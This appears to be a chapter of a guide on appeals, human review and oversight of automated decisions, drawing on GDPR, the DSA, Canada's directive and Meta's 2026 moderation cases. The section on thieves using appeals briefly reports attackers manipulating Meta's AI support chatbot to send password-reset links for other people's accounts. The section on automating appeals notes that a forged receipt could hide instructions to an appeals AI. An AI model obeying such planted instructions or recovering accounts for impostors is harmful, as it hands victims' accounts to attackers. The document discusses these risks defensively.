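Human review of an automated decision within two hours is possible. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that during Brazil's 2026 election Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. In the same month, Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Even a same-day answer was too slow for the organisers, who could not get back into the account for several hours after it reappeared.

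If the company cannot answer in time, it can give the customer what she needs while she waits. For example, the US rule that Bank of America was supposed to follow allows a longer investigation if the bank credits the disputed money first.

### Article 22C of the UK GDPR

Article 22C sets minimum safeguards for solely automated decisions that have a significant effect. The company must:

- give the person information about the decision;
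- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention;
- enable them to contest it.

In its draft guidance, the ICO says the information must be about the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The company should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the result. When it announces the decision, it should explain how to challenge it.

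"Representations" are the person's side of the story, including facts the company missed. The human reviewer must consider them along with the data the system used, and be able to change the outcome. Spot checks don't count here either, because the person affected has not asked for them. People will often use all three rights at once, so the joiner needs only one form.

Human intervention under Article 22C comes after the decision, and the company doesn't have to keep the account open in the meantime. A company could therefore comply with all four safeguards and still leave the joiner unable to pay her rent, so the time limit and interim access are very important.

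The EU's version, in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision. It doesn't list a right to information about the decision, but a person can use her right of access to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that this information must intelligibly explain how the company actually used her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The main practical difference is that a UK company has to offer the explanation, while an EU customer may have to know that she can ask for it.

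### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives stronger appeal rights to people who use social networks and other online platforms in the EU. It is a useful model for appeals over a locked payment account, although it would not normally cover one.

Article 17 requires a service to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their content or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The statement must be clear and specific, and must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the user supposedly broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

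Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to run a free complaints system that users can access for at least six months after the decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means".

That bar applies only to complaints, so a platform can still ban an account automatically, and the law guarantees a person's attention only to users who complain. The word "solely" also leaves room for an employee who clicks to confirm whatever the AI recommends. The four questions about who really decides refund claims apply to these appeals too.

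Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that, in cases handled by the German dispute body User Rights, the outcome matched the body's recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in platforms complying, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias.

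### Meta's account bans in 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals.

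That same month Camille Hanson found that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion. She and her husband, who live in Portugal, used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of this and other cases. Meta accused Hanson of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. It never identified the post that had broken the rules, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, so she had nothing specific to answer.

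More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The Oversight Board heard similar complaints in more than 750 public comments. Many users said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some said they had paid for a subscription with human support and still got no useful help. These reports come from people with a grievance, and some of them probably did break the rules. The board cannot take up these users' appeals because its charter doesn't cover them.

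Meta told the New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new AI but much better evidence about Meta's appeals process, because someone wrongly banned needs the same remedy whichever tool imposed the ban.

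It is still unclear whether a person read Hanson's appeal. Constantin calls the rejection automated, but Meta's stated policy is that people decide such cases. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, describes a later case that raises the same doubt. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September, and Meta told her within minutes of her appeal that the case was closed. She could reach only chatbots. A person could hardly have examined her account in that time, though Meta may have rejected the appeal on a formality without any examination. Wallace reports, citing the Financial Times, that by June language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

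The 13% figure provides little evidence about any of this. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the full statement, which refers to the average result of Meta's own tests of "enforcing against violating content" and doesn't mention appeals. The AI could do worse than average in some languages or on some types of rule, and Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful bans. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta makes 20% more decisions, the number of mistakes rises by about 4%.

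### Whether a more accurate AI may decide appeals

Suppose the payment company's AI wrongly locks 13% fewer accounts than its staff would. Of 10,000 honest customers whose accounts come under suspicion, employees would lock out 1,000 and the AI locks out 870. Suppose all 870 appeal. If a second AI trained on the same data hears the appeals and repeats the mistake in 70% of them, 609 customers stay locked out. If employees hear the appeals instead, get 10% of them wrong and make mistakes unrelated to the AI's, 87 customers stay locked out.

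Employees are less accurate overall but do better on appeals, because so many appeals involve cases that the first AI got wrong. So the company should test any appeals AI on the first AI's known mistakes rather than on ordinary cases. It should test its employees the same way, since people who see the AI's verdict first may repeat it. Both tests should include some appeals from real hijackers, to measure how often each reviewer lets one back in.

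An appeal may also contain evidence that the first model never had. A fraud model with a fixed list of inputs cannot use the joiner's receipt, so running it again gives the same answer. The Oversight Board says such a repeat is not an effective appeal. A language model can read the receipt and her explanation, and may well catch things a tired employee would miss. But a thief can forge a receipt or hide instructions to the AI in the document, and would try the same trick on thousands of accounts if it worked once.

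A person also has to answer for a refusal. Software could flag a run of similar complaints, but a person has to decide what to do about them and explain that decision to the customer, the ombudsman or a court. This would be true even if an AI made fewer mistakes on appeals than any employee.

Speed is the best argument for automating appeals. An AI can read the joiner's appeal at 9.05am on Monday, while an employee might not reach it until Tuesday. The company can get most of this benefit by letting the AI grant appeals but not reject them, the same rule that suits refund claims. The AI would reopen an account at once if the evidence were clear and the owner had passed an identity check, and send every other appeal to an employee with a summary. An EU platform would still need qualified staff to supervise the appeals the AI grants, because Article 20 makes no exception for decisions in the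 user's favour.

### How often appeals succeed

Overturn rates depend heavily on which cases the publisher counts. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The figures mix automated and human decisions.

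| Who heard the challenge | Period | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online platforms in the EU | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| EU dispute bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases in which it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions only | By March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
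| Medicare Advantage insurers | 2024 | About 470,000 | 80.7%, fully or partly |

Appeals Centre Europe also decided 7,378 cases in users' favour by default because the platform had not sent it the content within 30 days. If those count as wins, users won 88% of cases instead of 59%. A default decision shows only that the platform failed to co-operate, and it often left users frustrated because nobody had examined their case. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The 35% rate for suspensions is therefore based on a small share of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the platforms chose which ones to send.

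User Rights has the same problem. It found 84.4% of the platforms' decisions unjustified, compared with 72.1% where it carried out a full legal review. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that in disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected to see the material, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information.

In the US, the reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. About 380,000 of those appeals succeeded at least partly. That is 9% of all refusals but 81% of those appealed, so an insurer could cite the first figure and a critic the second, much as each side in *Mathews v. Eldridge* chose the reversal rate that suited it. Neither figure is the error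 rate, because most patients never appealed and some appeals succeeded on new evidence. MedCity News (2026) gives a lower overturn rate of 67% for 2025, but that figure covers only the largest insurers, so it doesn't show that the rate fell.

### Reasons that would help a criminal

A thief who learns exactly why the app locked an account can avoid the same mistake next time. Disclosing some facts is much more dangerous than disclosing others, so the company should decide about each one separately.

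| Fact behind the lock | Tell the joiner? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New phone and new recipient | Yes | She can explain both, and thieves already expect companies to notice them |
| "Customer for 0 days" | Yes | She can prove that it is wrong |
| Score and threshold | No | A thief could test small changes until the score fell below the threshold |
| Phone apparently linked to earlier thefts | Not at first | A real thief would throw the phone away |
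| Report of suspected money laundering | No | Telling her may be a crime |

A joiner who isn't told about the link to earlier thefts can't correct it if it's wrong. The company can solve this by asking for evidence that would clear her, such as the phone's serial number and receipt. She can then disprove the link without learning that it exists.

Money-laundering law lets a company explain less. A UK company that suspects money laundering generally has to report it to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff who tell the customer about the report can commit an offence, known as tipping off, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The company can still accept the customer's appeal, examine her evidence and correct its own mistakes. It should use the same neutral wording for these account locks as for others whose reasons it has to withhold, so that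 a vague message doesn't reveal that it made a report.

Secrecy also needs an end date. If the firm asks the agency for consent to release the money, the agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal normally blocks the payment for up to 31 more days, unless a court extends that period. An employee should review the lock when each period ends.

Under the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret has to give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ombudsman could review the payment company's fraud signals and make the same decision.

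### When a thief uses the appeal

A hijacker can also appeal, and will say the same things as a customer who has lost her phone. In 2026 attackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot by asking it to recover accounts that weren't theirs. A faulty recovery tool let them direct password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses that Meta had never verified, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. The attack lasted nearly seven weeks. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) reports that Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May and told the authorities in Maine that it affected 20,225 people. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure in its title. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and made affected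 users reset their passwords.

A chatbot can safely record the details of an appeal, but it should not be able to choose where a reset link goes. Separate software should send links only to an address that the customer verified before the dispute began, even if the chatbot requests a different one. A customer who has lost access to that address could prove her identity on a video call. The app would then send an alert to her old contact details and wait a day before changing them, which gives the real owner time to object if the caller is an impostor. The delay does an honest customer little harm if her rent and other regular payments still go out.

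People whose accounts really were hijacked can also find that no appeal covers them. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, Constantin reports. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. EU dispute bodies might not have helped her. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, and Hungary's dispute body has rejected disputes over suspensions that followed a hack because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge. The payment company should ask every locked-out customer whether someone else has had control of the account. If so, an employee should find out when the takeover happened and ignore what the thief did from then on when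 deciding whether to restore the account.

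## Assigning safeguards by level and checking them after launch

The payment company now needs a rule for assigning these safeguards to its features. The simplest is to attach a fixed set of safeguards to each consequence level, as Canada's government does. The company has to check after launch whether each set is strong enough.

### What Canada requires at each level

The Canadian questionnaire places a system at one of four levels, and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the safeguards the department must have at each level. The table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a redraft the government circulated before it amended the directive on 24 June 2025, so the adopted wording may differ in places. The row on peer review agrees with the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

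| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same | The notice also links to an explanation of the system | Same as III |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same | A person makes the final decision | Same as III |
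| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for anyone refused | Same as II | Same as II |
| Training | How to use and explain the system | Same | Also its technical workings, repeated regularly | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Same | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 version was looser at the lower levels, requiring no notice at Level I and no special approval below Level III. The amendment kept the rule on final decisions. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, a legal commentary that cites the 2025 text, confirms that a person must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. She adds that the directive does not address that person's tendency to trust the machine.

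The table omits recourse because the requirement is the same at every level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists it among the baseline requirements for every system, along with legal advice and testing and monitoring outcomes. So even a department with a Level I system must offer people whatever means of challenge apply to their decision. But Mabkhout points out that the directive creates no new means of challenge, so a person whose only option is a slow court case is no better off. The redraft would have required recourse to be "timely, effective, and easy to access", and a company that borrows the scheme should keep that wording.

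### Safeguards for the payment app's four features

| Feature | Verification | Log | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense label (Level I) | The label is one of the user's own categories; a monthly sample against the tax rules | Suggestion, model version and the user's choice | None for single labels | She changes the label |
| Payment hold (Level II) | Source data, then the customer's confirmation through a secure channel | Full record, trimmed once the time for appeals has passed | The cases in the review band where it prevents most harm; every hold expires after a day unless an employee extends it | Same day, by a link in the email |
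| Account lock (Level III) | A second independent source, such as the mobile network | Full record, then a restricted archive | Two people working separately before every lock, and a third if they disagree | One day, without logging in; essential payments continue |
| Refund decision (Level III) | The merchant's or courier's own delivery record | Full record, including prompts and tool calls | One person before every refusal, and before any payment that a merchant has to fund | Two weeks, with a new reviewer |

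**Expense label.** The joiner can correct most wrong labels herself. The monthly sample is for tax mistakes that she would not recognise.

A payment hold that delays a timber order by a day is annoying but almost completely reversible, so reviewers can concentrate on the holds that could do the most damage. The expiry time protects customers whose cases nobody reviews. A held house deposit gets the same safeguards as a lock, plus a two-hour limit on appeals.

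Reopening a wrongly locked account does not restore a tenancy the customer lost because of the lock, so reviewers have to check the case before the account is locked. While they decide, the app blocks payments to new recipients, which prevents most thefts and does much less harm to an honest customer than a full lock.

The joiner may never challenge a refused refund, so a person has to check the refusal first. One reviewer is enough because a refusal, unlike a lock, leaves her with the rest of her money.

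### Objections to using levels

Levels turn small differences in harm into large differences in protection. On Canada's scale, a system that scores 85 of the 169 points rounds to 50%, which is Level II, and may decide alone, but at 86 points it reaches Level III and a person has to make every final decision. If the payment company used this scale for a feature that makes 10,000 decisions a month, the extra point would add £50,000 a month in reviews at £5 each, although customers would face almost the same harm at either score.

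Canada makes the jumps between levels smaller by introducing safeguards at different levels. Reasons for individual decisions start at Level II, final human decisions at Level III and the second expert at Level IV. A company can also split a feature that falls across two levels, as the payment app does with house deposits. Some jump is unavoidable, because a person either makes the final decision or doesn't.

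A £50,000 jump also gives the company a reason to rate its own feature as less harmful than it is. Canadian departments face the same temptation because they fill in the questionnaire about their own systems. The government uses peer review to address this. According to the Government of Canada's guide, reviewers should first check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department then publishes the review or a summary of it.

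Peer review can catch a system that a department has rated at Level II instead of Level III, but not one it has rated too low, at Level I, because Level I systems get no peer review. The department also chooses the reviewers, although the guide recommends outsiders and requires them to declare conflicts of interest.

An organisation may also leave an assessment unpublished. Mabkhout found only 32 published assessments, while the government's AI register listed more than 400 systems, though the directive does not cover all of those systems and some were still only under study. She attributes the slow progress partly to the directive's weak legal force. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the same register, likewise notes that how well impact assessments work depends on an institution's incentives.

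A department can understate harm in good faith too. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared what applicants wrote on Reddit with the official assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visa applications by risk. They concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Applicants who post online may have had more trouble than most, but they are well placed to notice a kind of harm that the questionnaire leaves out.

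The payment company can reduce both problems by having someone outside the product team set each level after talking to customers who have suffered the error. That person should also re-rate a few randomly chosen Level I features every year.

Another objection is that levels overlook small harms to many people. Suppose a faulty label makes 500,000 traders overpay their tax by £4 each. Together they lose £2 million, but the label stays at Level I because no trader loses much, and hardly anyone will complain about £4.

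Moving the label to Level III would be a poor remedy because a £5 review would save only £4, but a £20,000 audit of the tax rules behind the labels would be well worth the money. The company should keep the level as a measure of harm to one person and set a separate limit on total harm, above which it has to audit the whole feature. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat similarly suggests that departments review an assessment more often if the system handles high volumes or affects many people.

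### Scaling safeguards continuously

The company could replace levels with protection that rises smoothly with harm. For example, it could give each refused claim a second reviewer with a probability equal to the amount claimed divided by £3,000. A £30 claim would have a 1% chance of a second review, the joiner's £600 claim would have a 20% chance, and a claim of £3,000 or more would always get one. Nobody would lose a safeguard because of a single point, and lowering an estimate slightly would save the company only a little.

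But outsiders would find such a system hard to check. The joiner could not tell whether she should have had a second reviewer. A regulator would have to examine the company's estimate of harm for every claim, whereas under a system of levels it can check whether a person reviewed each refusal. The formula would also assign a second reviewer only 2% of the time when a customer needs £60 for food.

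Some safeguards, such as the right to appeal, can't vary by degrees. The company should use levels to set the minimum safeguards every customer gets, and a continuous scale for anything beyond that minimum, such as which cases reviewers see first and how many decisions the company re-examines.

### A trial period without locks

Before the account lock goes live, the company can run the model for a month without letting it lock any accounts. The model scores every account and the company logs which ones it would have locked, while the existing protections stay in place.

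Suppose the model would have locked 400 accounts, each with an estimated probability of hijacking above 75%. If it is well calibrated, at least 300 of those accounts should turn out to be hijacked. The company waits six weeks after the trial to count them because some victims take that long to notice a theft. If it can confirm only 60 hijackings by then, the model is far from ready. If the company had locked the accounts during the trial, it might never have learned that most of them had not been hijacked.

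A silent trial cannot show whether reviewers will read the files, whether thieves will adapt or whether customers can find the appeal form. To learn that, the company has to launch the lock for a small group, say 1% of accounts, with all the Level III safeguards. The Government of Canada similarly counts a system as in production in its redraft once the system affects real clients, even during beta testing.

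### Why appeals cannot measure errors

Once the feature is live, counting only successful appeals as errors can hide most of its mistakes, because many wrongly blocked customers may not appeal. On the day the app flagged and blocked 5,895 payments, 4,995 of them were genuine. If 2% of those 4,995 customers appealed and 80% of them won, the company would reverse about 80 decisions. A manager could then report that only 1.4% of blocks were overturned on appeal, although 85% of the blocks were wrong.

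The 1.4% can also improve while the app makes the same mistakes. If the company makes the appeal form harder to find and only 0.5% of the wrongly blocked customers use it, reversals fall to about 20, or 0.3% of blocks.

The success rate among appeals is no more reliable. It is 80% here, close to the true figure only because every appeal came from an honest customer. If 2% of the 900 fraudsters also appeal and lose, the success rate drops to 68%. Published overturn rates have the same weakness. Appeals are still a good way to discover what kinds of mistake the app makes, as with the joiner's complaint about her start date, but they can't show how common those mistakes are.

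### Re-examining decisions that nobody appealed

To estimate the error rate, the company has to take a random sample of unappealed decisions and have employees decide them again blind, as it does with refund recommendations. The employees should see any evidence that has arrived since the original decision, such as the merchant's confirmation that the joiner ordered timber.

After those 100 honest customers have appealed, 5,795 blocks remain, of which 4,895 are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about 253 errors, so the company could estimate that roughly 80% to 89% of unappealed blocks are wrong. Reviewing the sample would take 20 hours at four minutes a case. The company should also remedy the errors it finds for the customers affected.

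Account locks should produce far fewer errors, because two people have approved each one. Suppose the company re-examines 300 random locks and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean cases, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean cases.

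If one lock in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 300 will still contain no errors 22% of the time. A single error in the sample raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the employees recognise every wrongful lock they review. If they miss half, the limit is 2%. The company can measure the share they miss by mixing in old locks that it already knows were wrong.

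A low overall rate also doesn't mean the rate is low for every group. If only 2% of locks involve a new phone, a sample of 300 locks will include only about six of them and could easily miss the fault that affected the joiner. The company should take a separate sample of any group it has reason to worry about.

Random samples are a poor way to find missed cases. Of the 994,105 payments that the app let through that day, only about 100, or one in 10,000, were fraudulent, so a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include none. To find them, the company should use reports of theft and re-examine extra payments that scored just below the threshold.

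### When to tighten, suspend or reopen

The company should write down its triggers before launch, when there are no poor results that people might want to excuse. The table gives example triggers for the account lock, but the right figures depend on the company's own costs and caseload.

| Action | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Two or more errors in 300 re-examined locks | Raise the threshold for locks and take another sample |
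| Tighten | Reviewers catch fewer than 80 of 100 planted errors | Reduce caseloads and retrain reviewers on the errors they missed |
| Tighten | More than one appeal in 20 takes longer than a day | Add staff or propose fewer locks |
| Suspend | Reviewers reject over half of a week's proposed locks | Stop new locks until the company has fixed the model |
| Suspend | The same false input appears in several files | Stop all locks that rely on that input |
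| Suspend | The log stops recording inputs or reviewers | Stop new locks until the log works again |
| Reopen | One error has a cause that other cases may share | Search the log and correct every affected case, whether or not the customer appealed |

Some triggers will go off by chance. If reviewers normally reject 5% of proposed locks, they will reject three or more in a batch of 20 about once in every 13 batches, even when nothing has changed. A few rejections in a small batch are therefore a bad reason to suspend a feature, though they could justify a closer look. Twenty files with the same false start date are a stronger reason, because chance does not produce them.

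A suspension also needs a fallback. If the company switches off the account lock without one, hijackers can empty accounts until the lock is back on. The app should switch to identity checks and limits on new recipients, and the company should test that arrangement beforehand.

The company will notice these triggers only if employees record what goes wrong. The Government of Canada's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrides the system, and use these records to correct faults. It listed the proposal among the protections for people with disabilities, whose difficulties an average error rate can hide.

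The same review proposed asking departments how serious the impact would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. A company can use that question to reconsider a feature's level after launch. If locked-out customers are losing homes more often than expected, the company has to strengthen the safeguards even if the error rate hasn't changed.

### Evidence for relaxing a safeguard

A safeguard that works well can look unnecessary. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 account locks, reviewers stop 120 wrongful ones, and a random sample of the other 880 contains no errors. Without the reviews, 120 more honest customers would have lost access to their accounts, but a manager who looks only at the clean sample might conclude that the reviews are a waste of money.

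The company should instead measure how many errors the safeguard itself prevents. At £5.90 per case, the second and third reviews of proposed locks are worthwhile if they prevent one £3,000 wrongful lock in about 500 cases. To be 95% confident that the reviews prevent fewer than that, the company would need about 1,500 random cases in which they prevented none (by the rule of three), so 300 such cases would be far too few.

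Even with that evidence, the company should start by dropping the second reviewer for only a random tenth of cases, re-examine those cases, and bring the reviewer back if errors rise. A new version of the model needs its own silent trial and samples, because 1,500 good results from version 7.3 are weak evidence about version 7.4.

A company should keep notice and appeal however good the results are. A customer whose account it has wrongly locked needs them even if the error rate is one in 1,000, and they take little work to run when errors are rare because few people need to use them.
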